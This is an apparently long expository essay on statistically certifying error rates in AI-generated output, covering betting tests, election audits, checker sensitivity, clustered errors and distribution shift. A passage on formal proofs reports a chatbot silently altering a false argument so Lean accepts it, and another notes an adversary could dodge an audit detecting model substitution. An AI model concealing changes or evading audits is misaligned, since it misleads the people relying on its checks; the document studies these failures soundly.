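Suppose we test whether 34 of the 722 manuscripts are wrong. The fair probability that the next check finds a wrong manuscript starts at 4.7% and reaches 5.1% after 59 clean checks. A gambler who stakes everything on a clean result each time has about 20.5 units after the 60th clean check, which is enough to rule out 34 wrong manuscripts. For 33, the gambler has only about 19 units, which is not enough. The game therefore gives the same limit of 33 as the exact calculation for a clean sample.

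Other strategies are not that sharp, but they still work after an error is found. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) compares betting intervals with intervals that estimate the spread from the data, for samples from a fixed list. When both use the same bets, the betting interval ends up no wider than the other. It is still not known how narrow any interval could be in this setting.

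The betting method also works for losses of different sizes. In the earlier example of 60 checks with three misprints and no broken proofs, Hoeffding's inequality limited the average loss to about 16% of the maximum loss L, and sorting the errors into classes lowered the limit to 6%. Staking everything on each check lowers it to 4.9%. But the user must choose that strategy before seeing the verdicts, and with it, one broken proof would have left no bound.

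None of this protects against the producer in the opening example, who throws away each failed sample. Each time the producer starts over with a new score, they get another 5% chance of passing by luck. To prevent this, the score has to carry over from one sample to the next and include every verdict.

### Election audits

Election officials use sequential checking to confirm results. In a *risk-limiting audit*, a method developed largely by Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, auditors check the reported winner against a random sample of paper ballots. If the reported winner actually lost, the audit has a large chance, set in advance, of leading to a full hand count that corrects the result. With a 5% risk limit, this chance is at least 95%.

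The audit tests whether the reported winner really won, which doesn't require measuring the vote shares precisely. Suppose one of two candidates reportedly received 55% of the votes. The auditor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.1 (0.55/0.50) for every sampled ballot for the reported winner and by 0.9 (0.45/0.50) for every sampled ballot for the loser, and stops when the score reaches 20. If the reported winner actually tied or lost, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This is Wald's test again, and UC Berkeley's *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* includes it among its methods.

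If the reported share of 55% is right, the audit takes about 600 ballots on average. If the share is 51%, both as reported and in fact, it takes about 15,000, because each ballot provides much weaker evidence. *Best Practices*, a guide to post-election audits, objects to auditing a fixed percentage of ballots because that often means counting more or fewer than the result requires.

If the score doesn't reach 20, the auditors examine more ballots. They usually do this in rounds, which *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) describes as more efficient than adding one ballot at a time. The auditors can switch to a full hand count at any time, and one reasonable rule is to do so when the sample reaches a set maximum size. They never overturn a result based on a sample, so a correct result always stands.

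*Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) proposes including each ballot in the sample independently, with the same small probability. Polling places can then start sampling on election night, before anyone knows the margin. If the reported margins in the 2016 US presidential election were correct, a 1% sample with a 5% risk limit would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the outcome in 42 states. The other states would have been more likely to need additional ballots.

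Audits can also focus on the items where errors could do the most damage. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes drawing batches of ballots with probabilities proportional to the largest error each could contain. Financial auditors similarly select accounts with probabilities proportional to their dollar value. A user of AI findings could give a theorem that supports 50 others a higher chance of selection than an isolated one, provided the calculation accounts for the unequal chances.

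The same design would suit a body of AI findings if the user had time for the full check. Checking all 722 manuscripts at 8 hours each would take 5,776 hours, or about 3.4 person-years. Checking a million findings would take about 4,700 person-years, so the user would have to give up on certifying the output. The user may then discard good output, whereas an election audit that sampling can't settle still finds the right winner through a full count.

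### Looking for the weakest part of the output

Developers of AI systems often test only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one in light of the last. Zhou and colleagues studied what an auditor can conclude from such a search. They define a failure mode as a group containing at least a given share of all inputs, here 5%, on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold. At each step, the auditor chooses any group that large, bets that the system's accuracy on it is below the threshold, and draws a case from it at random. If no failure mode exists, the auditor's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however the auditor chooses the groups.

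They applied the method to a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from hospital notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with the experts in 88% of comparisons, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. Eleven of the 28 categories fell short of the 83% threshold.

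Each category makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons, so a failure mode has to cover more than one category. The two worst categories together make up 7.1%, with an average accuracy of 63%. An auditor who knew this could bet on an accuracy of 63%. Every error would multiply the money by 0.37/0.17, or 2.2, and every correct answer would multiply it by 0.63/0.83, or 0.76. The money would reach 20 after roughly 25 to 30 checks on average.

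The automated auditor in the experiment had to find the weak categories itself. It began with 20 random comparisons, trained a model to predict where the pipeline would fail, and retrained it after every new verdict. Zhou and colleagues ran the audit 40 times, with up to 400 comparisons each, and tested several ways of turning the verdicts into a score. The method that needed the fewest comparisons, SR-LR-UI, adjusts its estimate of the failure rate as it goes. It also splits its betting money among many possible starting points, so that losses during the search don't ruin the later bets. Only an auditor given the weak categories in advance did better. Results were similar with a threshold of 85%.

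A uniform random sample is poorly suited to this task. Four hundred random comparisons would include only about 14 from each category, enough to estimate the worst category's error rate to within about 26 percentage points. But the same 400 would be enough to estimate the pipeline's overall error rate of 12% to within 3 points. The adaptive auditor's sample can't be used for that, because the auditor deliberately oversamples the weak categories.

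The two methods also differ in what a good result means. A uniform sample with few errors supports an upper bound on the overall error rate, no matter who draws it. When an AI system passes an adaptive audit, the result directly shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass can imply that no failure mode exists, but only in the long run and only if the auditor is certain to find any that does exist. In their simulations with science questions, auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems with a built-in weakness in chemistry.

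A user who wants both kinds of evidence can draw two samples and allow each a 2.5% chance of a false conclusion. Certifying an overall error rate below 1% then takes about 368 clean checks in the uniform sample instead of 299, and the adaptive auditor must reach 40 units instead of 20 to report a failure mode.

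## What happens to the guarantee when the checker makes mistakes?

Every limit so far has assumed that the checker is always right. If referees overlook some broken proofs, a clean sample of 60 manuscripts shows only that at most 33 of the 722 have errors these referees would have noticed. The total number of wrong manuscripts could be higher.

### Missed errors

A checker's *sensitivity*, s, is the probability that the checker recognises a wrong finding as wrong. Suppose a share p of the findings is wrong and the checker never objects to a correct one. A randomly drawn finding then gets the verdict "wrong" with probability ps. After n clean checks, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 3/n on ps, and dividing by s gives

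$$p \le \frac{3}{ns}$$

If referees recognise only 27% of errors, roughly the rate a well-known study of peer review found, 60 clean checks put an upper bound of about 18% on the error rate. Up to about 130 manuscripts could then contain errors, compared with 33 if referees recognised every error. The table shows how this affects a user who wants to certify an error rate of 1%.

| Sensitivity | Upper limit after 299 clean checks | Clean checks needed to certify 1% |
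| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 332 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 373 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 27% | 3.7% | 1,109 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 2,995 |

At 8 hours a check, the referees with 27% sensitivity need 5.2 person-years to certify 1%, compared with 1.4 for referees who miss nothing.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation for a much weaker checker, a test meant to catch companies that sell access to one language model but secretly run a cheaper one. In its example, a company cheats on 10% of requests, and the test flags only 1% of those but never flags an honest response. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the company, so a 95% chance of catching it takes about 3,000 audits, compared with 29 for a perfect test.

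So a large sample can make up for a poor checker, but only if someone knows s, which is an average over the wrong findings in this particular body of output. Suppose a referee catches every misquoted theorem but never a gap in a long estimate. If the two faults are equally common, the referee's sensitivity is 50%. If the next version of the AI model quotes theorems correctly but still leaves gaps, the sensitivity falls to zero, and no number of clean checks can put an upper limit on the error rate. An adversary can cause the same failure on purpose. For example, a company that knew which 1% of its cheating the test detects would avoid those cases.

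### False alarms

Checkers also reject correct findings. With a *false alarm rate* of f, the probability that a random check ends in the verdict "wrong" is

$$q = ps + (1-p)f$$

Suppose an expert with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% checks 1,000 findings, of which 10 are wrong. The expert flags 8 of the wrong ones and about 50 of the 990 correct ones. Six out of seven flags are therefore false, and the apparent error rate is almost 6%, although the true rate is 1%.

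Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If q̂ is the share of findings that the checker flags in the sample, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q - f}{s - f}$$

In the example this is (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1%, which matches the true error rate. However, the subtraction removes most of the flag share but none of its sampling error. In a sample of 1,000, the share of flags has a 95% margin of about 1.4 percentage points, which the division increases to 1.9, so the corrected estimate runs from −0.9% to 2.9%. The estimate is also very sensitive to f, the false alarm rate. A user who believes f is 4% would estimate an error rate of 2.3%, and one who believes it is 6% would get −0.3%. More checks shrink the margin but don't correct for a wrong value of f.

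False alarms harm the guarantee less than missed errors do, because they push the limit up instead of down. If a user counts every flag as an error, calculates the Clopper–Pearson bound and divides it by s, the result is still a valid upper limit, but it may be too high to be useful. With a 5% false alarm rate, even flawless output has less than one chance in four million of passing 299 checks without a flag.

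False alarms also take little work to correct. The expert in the example raised 58 flags, and a colleague can re-examine those without touching the other 942 findings. Missed errors raise no flag, so finding them means going through the 942 again. The colleague has to be careful, because wrongly dismissing a real error lowers the sensitivity of the whole procedure.

### How many errors reviewers catch

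The best-known measurement of sensitivity in expert review comes from medicine. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 peer reviewers of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, three test papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors inserted. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

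Reviewers differed a lot in how many errors they noticed. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of noticing each error, it would have been about 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore much better than others, or some papers got a much closer reading. A sample's guarantee therefore depends on who does the checking.

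A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same papers to 15 language models and posted the results in an October 2026 preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. According to Geekweek, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors, the weakest found more than half, and the human reviewers found 27%. The human figure is slightly below the averages from 2008, perhaps because it includes the minor errors.

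The models might have seen the 2008 papers in training, so the team also planted errors in 58 clinical trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The best model found 99% of these errors. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that two other language models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. Both judges come from the same company as the best model. Blind scoring against a fixed key reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

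A more obvious problem with the comparison with people is that nobody asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, so many may have stopped once they found one that justified rejection. According to Geekweek, Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told *Science* that the comparison is somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking. Some of the reporting standards available to the models were also not yet in common use in 2008.

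Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, though. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who rejected a paper reported more errors than those who did not, even though the rejecting reviewers were the ones with a reason to stop. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed its biased randomisation, the error that reviewers caught most often. Among those who did not reject it, the share was below 40% for every paper. Most of these reviewers missed this fatal flaw even though they had not found another that would have given them a reason to stop.

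Neither 27% nor 96% carries over directly to a spot-check. A spot-check needs a verdict on the whole finding, so a referee can stop at the first fatal flaw. A paper with nine major errors gives the referee nine chances to find one. If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of catching each error, they would miss all nine only 5% of the time. A manuscript with one broken lemma offers a single chance, so the per-error figure is probably the better guide for AI output with few errors per finding. But that figure is for methodological errors in clinical trials, and referees could catch a larger or smaller share of the errors in machine-written proofs.

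With a sensitivity of 96%, certifying a 1% error rate takes only 311 clean checks. But Geekweek reports that the models also raised objections in 14% to 29% of cases where the papers contained no planted errors. At those rates, 311 correct papers would produce between 44 and 90 flags for human experts to examine. Some of these flags may be fair criticism. The models' most common objection to unaltered papers from leading journals was that the results didn't sufficiently support the conclusions.

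### When the definition of an error changes

Checkers sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for AI medical scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products in June and August 2026, producing 565 notes.

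A language model searched the notes for possible errors and proposed 13,678, of which 5,898 passed its own filter for importance. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each remaining candidate, with instructions to reject it if they found any defensible reason. If they disagreed, a third model decided. The panel upheld 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. Some notes of telephone consultations described a physical examination. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the patient's rash as if someone had examined it.

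Fox and colleagues then reviewed a fifth of the notes again with the same model, evidence and settings, but replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one. The share of candidate errors that the model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

The choice of checker mattered too, but less. Under the strict instruction, one of the two models alone flagged 27.8% of the sampled notes and the other flagged 54.8%. Adding the other model and the tiebreak to the stricter model changed the result by only one percentage point.

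Neither standard is clearly mistaken. Clinicians reviewed random samples of the upheld errors without knowing the panel's verdicts. A physician among the authors confirmed 20 out of 21, and an independent clinician confirmed 12 out of 12. But the samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated as important and then rejected, and the clinicians considered all 13 to be genuine failures. The panel had often rejected such candidates because they followed a convention of note-taking or seemed immaterial. By the clinicians' standard, then, the strict panel raises few false alarms but misses some genuine failures, and 13 selected candidates aren't enough to estimate how many.

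The same problem affects comparisons between studies. Omissions make up 54% to 86% of all errors in the published audits that Fox and colleagues cite, but only 23.1% in their own. The gap nearly disappeared when they compared their results with the one study that also counts notes instead of errors. That study found omissions in 18% of its notes, and theirs found them in 15.4%.

An upper limit of 1% from a spot-check is incomplete without the checker's definition of "wrong". In Fox and colleagues' experiment, a lenient checker upheld more than eight times as many errors as a strict one, and a bigger sample could not correct a difference that large.

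### How many errors expert vetting left in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, so any errors in them are human. FrontierMath is a rare case where a much more thorough review followed an early estimate of the error rate.

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. These errors included fatal ambiguities in the question and faults in the answer key or the answer-checking program. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. In June, after a human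 review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Those 147 problems were 42% of the original 350, the share also given in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

The 42% includes every error that Epoch addressed, so it is fairer to compare the original 7% with the third flagged for fatal errors. If all those flags were right and both figures used the same standard, the original estimate was only about a fifth of the actual rate of fatal errors. The true ratio is uncertain because some flags were probably wrong and Epoch had added new problems and corrected old ones in the meantime.

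Bad luck in a small sample is unlikely to explain the gap. If the 7% had come from just 30 random problems, two of them faulty, the 95% upper bound would have been about 20%. If a third of all problems were faulty, a random sample of 30 would contain two or fewer faulty ones only about once in 1,500 draws. Overlooked errors more plausibly explain most of the gap, since it is difficult to find a fault in a problem that takes a specialist hours or days to solve.

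### What a formal proof check covers

Lean can check almost perfectly whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement. The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the one the mathematician had in mind. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, which introduces 68 problems with formal statements, expresses confidence in a Lean-checked solution only if the formal statement is correct. AI systems had written 18 of the statements, and Epoch warned that these might contain errors.

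Even when the formal statement is correct, the formal proof can differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof of this fact using the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked a chatbot to write their argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who treated Lean's acceptance as a check on the written proof would have passed a wrong proof.

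The chatbot had to produce code that Lean would accept, and making the repair helped it do so. A translator with that goal will keep revising the argument until it is valid, and it has to change more when the original error is more serious. The procedure's sensitivity to errors in written proofs could therefore be close to zero, even though Lean itself makes no mistakes.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean code also proves a different bound on a term involving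 pressure, using a different argument and including an extra quantity.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The two differences don't show how common such mismatches are, because Bastounis and colleagues were looking for them. Comparing a random sample of the paper's lemmas with their Lean counterparts would let us estimate how common they are.

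That comparison takes expert time. Bastounis and colleagues used a chatbot to point out possible mismatches, which took about three minutes per passage, but they describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That result concerns the hardest possible cases, so it doesn't stop a specialist from comparing a particular lemma with its translation.

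Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants from the manuscript. A reader who only wants to use the theorem can compare the formal statement with the written one and rely on Lean for the proof, which is usually far longer than the statement. A reader who wants to borrow the method needs the written argument to be correct, so a referee still has to read it.

### Measuring and improving the checker

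The most direct way to learn a checker's sensitivity is to plant known errors among the findings without revealing which they are. Suppose a user plants 100 and the checker catches 80. The sensitivity is probably near 80%, but it could be lower. If the user splits the 5% risk evenly between this estimate and the sample, the lower limit on the sensitivity is 71%, and certifying a 1% error rate takes about 520 clean checks. Including the 100 planted errors, the checker has to check about 620 findings instead of 299. If the checker catches all 100, about 380 clean checks are enough.

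The calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A changed sign in a formula may be much easier to notice than a false assumption that runs through a whole proof. Real errors found earlier in similar output are better to plant than invented ones. They could come from the original versions of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised, though a referee who followed the news would recognise some of them.

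If the user already knows the reviewers' sensitivity, reviewers' time is better spent checking new findings than having two people check each one. Two reviewers who each catch 27% of errors, and whose misses are unrelated, catch 47% between them. Certifying a 1% error rate then takes 640 findings instead of 1,109, but each finding needs two checks, which brings the total to 1,280 checks.

Double review is more useful for estimating the sensitivity. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a sample, a second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The first reviewer caught 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a sensitivity of 60%. The estimate will be too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and Schroter and colleagues' results suggest that they would. In all three papers, reviewers noticed biased randomisation more often than any other error, and they often missed errors concerning the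 context of a study. The method doesn't work on a sample with no errors to compare, so the user has to plant some.

Training reviewers seems to help only a little. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned them to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and found small effects on the number of errors detected. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers*, a review of ten studies, also concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

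Disagreements about definitions call for a written standard. For the OpenAI manuscripts, it might state that a proof needing repair counts as an error, and that a Lean version counts as verification only if its statement matches the paper's. Two referees can test a draft of the standard on the same 20 or 30 manuscripts from outside the sample and rewrite it wherever they disagree because of a definition. If they still disagree afterwards, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, which gives the user a first indication of how often referees make mistakes.

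## Which findings does the guarantee cover?

An upper bound of 1% on 50,000 claims means that at most 500 of them are wrong. The bound doesn't limit where those 500 are. They could be spread across 500 documents or concentrated in ten, and they could include everything the AI system wrote about one subject. The calculation doesn't include claims missing from the list.

### Claims, documents and uses

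Suppose the 50,000 claims come from 1,000 documents with 50 claims each. If 1% of the claims are wrong, the share of documents containing an error can range from 1%, if the errors fill ten documents, to 50%, if each error is in a different document. If errors occur independently, the share is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%.

| Wrong claims | Faulty documents, errors bunched together | Faulty documents, errors independent | Faulty documents, errors spread out |
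| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% | 100% |

A user who wants at most 1% of documents to contain an error, however the errors are spread, therefore needs a claim error rate of at most 0.02%. Showing that requires checking about 15,000 randomly drawn claims and finding no errors. Finding no errors in 299 randomly drawn documents gives the same assurance, but at 50 claims per document that means checking 14,950 claims, which is almost the same amount of work.

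The choice of unit can also change how much a new model seems to have improved. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but that full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. Arithmetic alone can produce a gap like that. In documents of 50 independent claims, cutting the claim error rate by a third, from 3% to 2%, only lowers the share of documents with any error from 78% to 64%, a reduction of 19%.

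The gap was wider for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, according to the Substack writer karozieminski. Both writers note that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer, which gives each answer more chances to be wrong.

Which of two systems ranks better can depend on whether errors are counted by claim or by response. In a chart in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 has a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with at least one major error (22.0% against 20.6%). The differences are small and may be chance. The response figure also leaves out minor errors, so neither figure can be converted into the other.

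Kaur describes a case where the published numbers mix two units, prompts and responses. Anthropic reported in its Claude 2 model card that the model did worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. Users would want to know the rate per response, since responses are what they receive.

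The error rate per use can differ from both. Suppose 100 of 10,000 facts in a database are wrong, but those 100 receive half of all look-ups. The error rate is then 1% per fact and 50% per look-up. If no fact gets more than k times the average number of look-ups, the rate per look-up is at most k times the rate per fact. A user with a log of look-ups can avoid this conversion by sampling from the log at random. If 299 draws contain no errors, then with 95% confidence, at most 1% of the logged look-ups returned a wrong fact.

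### Errors that come in groups

Suppose the AI system misread its source for 50 of the 1,000 documents and got every claim in them wrong. The claim error rate is 5%. If an expert draws 300 claims individually from the whole list, the chance that all of them are correct is about one in five million. Grouping the errors in a few documents doesn't change this chance, because the bound is derived by counting errors, regardless of where they occur.

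But 300 claims drawn individually come from about 260 documents, and opening that many takes time. Drawing six documents and checking all 50 claims in each also gives 300 claims, but there is a 73% chance that the six include none of the 50 bad documents, and then the expert finds no errors. An expert who applied the rule of three to those 300 claims would report an upper bound of 1%, when the true rate is 5%. A valid bound has to be based on the number of documents checked. From six clean documents, the expert can conclude only that at most 39% of all documents contain an error, and so that at most 39% of the claims are wrong.

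The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over one sign error are a small group of this kind. A sample of 60 manuscripts drawn individually from the 722 has a 23% chance of including at least one of them. The referees could instead draw 31 of the 372 result families and read everything in them, which is again about 60 manuscripts. If all three withdrawn manuscripts belong to the same family, the referees have an 8% chance of finding all three and a 92% chance of finding none. The expected number found is 0.25 either way, but the family sample is more likely to miss all three.

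Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*, the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling method divided by its variance under simple random sampling. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. If an expert checks m claims in each sampled document,

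$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance that lies between documents. It is 0 if an error in one claim makes errors in the same document's other claims neither more nor less likely, and 1 if each document is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so an estimate from 300 claims in 15 documents is about as precise as one from 62 claims drawn individually.

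*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each prompt and measured an intraclass correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. Errors in legal question-answering seem less clustered. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), most faulty answers contained a single unsupported claim, although one of the more reliable systems produced one answer with eight such claims and another with nine.

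For a confidence interval around an average score, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a *clustered standard error*, which estimates the correlation ρ from the sample. This doesn't work for a clean sample, because the verdicts are all the same and contain no information about ρ. The expert has to take ρ from other data or assume a value. The table shows how much the guarantee depends on ρ for a clean sample of 15 documents with 20 checked claims each.

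| Treatment of the 300 clean claims | 95% upper bound on the claim error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 300 independent claims | 1.0% |
| ρ = 0.2, document error rates follow a beta distribution | 2.6% |
| ρ = 0.2, least favourable pattern | 4.3% |
| 62 independent claims | 4.7% |
| 15 documents, no assumption about ρ | 18% |

Kaur warns against the method in the fourth row because the design effect describes variances and the Clopper–Pearson formula needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends the beta model in the second row instead. In this example, the fourth row's limit happens to be on the safe side, while the beta model's limit would be too low under the least favourable error pattern with the same ρ. In that pattern, about four-fifths of the documents have no errors and the rest have an error rate of about 23%. I would use the last row for a guarantee and the others only for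 planning.

Checking several claims per document can still save time. Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to read a document and another 5 to check each claim. Checking one claim in each of 62 documents takes 36 hours, and checking 20 claims in each of 15 documents takes 32.5 hours for about the same precision. Checking 5 claims in each of 23 documents takes 21 hours and gives slightly better precision than either. But a user who wants a bound free of assumptions should check one claim per document, and draw documents with probabilities proportional to their number of claims so that every claim has the same chance of being checked.

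### A clean result from eight files

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, encountered both sides of this problem with AI code review. Kwon planted a defect in each of eight code files and had several review systems examine every file three times. One system, in which two AI models listed findings separately and then revised their lists after seeing each other's, produced 178 claims. Another language model judged none of them wrong, but couldn't decide on one.

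From zero errors in 178 claims, Kwon calculates a 95% limit of about 2.1%, but declines to call it an upper bound on the error rate. (This is the upper end of a two-sided interval; the rule of three gives 1.7%.) The formula assumes 178 independent trials, but the claims came from only eight files. Counting each file as one trial gives a bound of 31%. Even that bound would require the files to be a random sample from some larger population, and Kwon built them for the study.

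The 178 claims need no bound because the judge checked all of them. The error rate in that list is zero, apart from the judge's own mistakes. A bound would be useful only for code the system hasn't reviewed yet, and eight hand-made files can't provide one.

The grouping also removed a result that Kwon could have published. A different two-pass system, in which the models didn't see each other's lists, found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a single pass. If the 24 runs are independent, the difference has a p-value of 0.017. But repeated runs on the same file mostly agreed. With eight files and four systems, there were 32 combinations of file and system, and in 21 of them all three runs found the defect or all three missed it.

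When each file is treated as one unit, the two-pass system did better on five files, worse on none and the same on three. If the systems were equally good, each of the five differences would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of all five going the same way is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 0.0625. The p-value for a second comparison rose from 0.019 to 0.109. The results were fragile even without this change, since correcting for the four comparisons would have raised both original p-values to 0.068.

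Kwon concludes that eight files were too few to show an effect from the second pass, not that there was none. An 80% chance of detecting an effect would require 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect. Repeating the same eight files more times would not make up for having too few.

Kaur similarly argues that a tester who attacks a model with a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last response, has run only one trial. An independent repetition has to start from scratch, with a different tester or random seed.

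### Small fields inside a large body

If 1% of all findings are wrong, every finding in one field could still be wrong, as long as that field makes up no more than 1% of the total. After 60 checks of the OpenAI manuscripts that found no errors, the upper bound is 33 wrong manuscripts, which could include all 30 of the number-theory manuscripts that Kevin Buzzard read.

Most samples contain few findings from any one small field. If a large body of findings is divided equally among 100 fields, a sample of 299 has about three from each on average, and any given field has a 5% chance of not appearing. If three findings from a field are checked and none is wrong, the upper bound on that field's error rate is 63%.

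A reader who cares about only one field, and chose it before the checking began, needs 299 clean checks from that field and no checks from the others. Certifying all 100 fields takes far more checks.

| What the user wants to certify | Clean checks | Person-years at 8 hours a check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 1% wrong on average over all fields | 299 | 1.4 |
| At most 1% wrong in each field, separate 95% confidence | 29,900 | 141 |
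| At most 1% wrong in each field, 95% confidence for all jointly | 75,700 | 356 |
| At most 5% wrong in each field, 95% confidence for all jointly | 14,900 | 70 |

With separate confidence, each field's bound has its own 5% chance of being false. If every field had an error rate just above 1%, about five of the 100 would pass anyway. That is a problem for a user who chooses a field after seeing which ones passed. Joint confidence avoids this problem by allowing each field only a 0.05% chance of a false bound, which requires 757 clean checks per field instead of 299.

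These numbers assume that each field contains many thousands of findings. If a field contains only 100, certifying that at most one is wrong takes 78 clean checks, or 98 with joint confidence, so the expert might as well check them all.

A user who can't check enough findings to certify each field separately should still spread the sample evenly across fields. If there are 100 fields of equal size and an expert checks three random findings from each, 300 clean checks support the same overall bound of 1% as a sample drawn from the whole list. The bound holds even if error rates differ between fields, because such differences make a clean result less likely for a given overall error rate. Even sampling also ensures that the expert sees findings from every field, which a sample from the whole list may not. For safety tests, Kaur goes further and recommends a separate report for each category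 of harm and each model.

### Output that doesn't exist yet

A guarantee based on a random sample of last month's findings doesn't cover next month's, because those had no chance of being in the sample. Users usually want to rely on next month's findings too, but the error rate can change even if the system doesn't. Suppose an AI system gets every question about inheritance tax wrong. If such questions go from 0.1% of last month's output to 60% of next month's, the error rate goes from at least 0.1% to at least 60%.

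Kaur checked how closely the prompts in two public safety tests resemble 9,089 real user queries. On one similarity score, the test prompts averaged 0.18 when compared with each other and 0.057 when compared with the queries. This shows that the tests don't represent ordinary use, though they might still resemble real attacks. A clean result on the tests therefore doesn't limit how high the harm rate could be in ordinary use, unless someone can justify a link between the two.

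Several experiments show that guarantees can fail badly on data unlike the data used for calibration. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested a method that withholds uncertain answers to keep the average error among released answers below a target, here 10%. When the method was calibrated on one dataset and applied to another, such as from news text to social media, the error among released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 runs. In the other two, the system withheld all or nearly all of its answers.

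A guarantee can fail on new data even when accuracy is unchanged. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) used language models to classify network traffic, with sets of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. On traffic from a different dataset, two models still chose the right label 77% to 78% of the time, but their sets never contained it. The cut-off for including a label was based on how confident the models had been on the original data.

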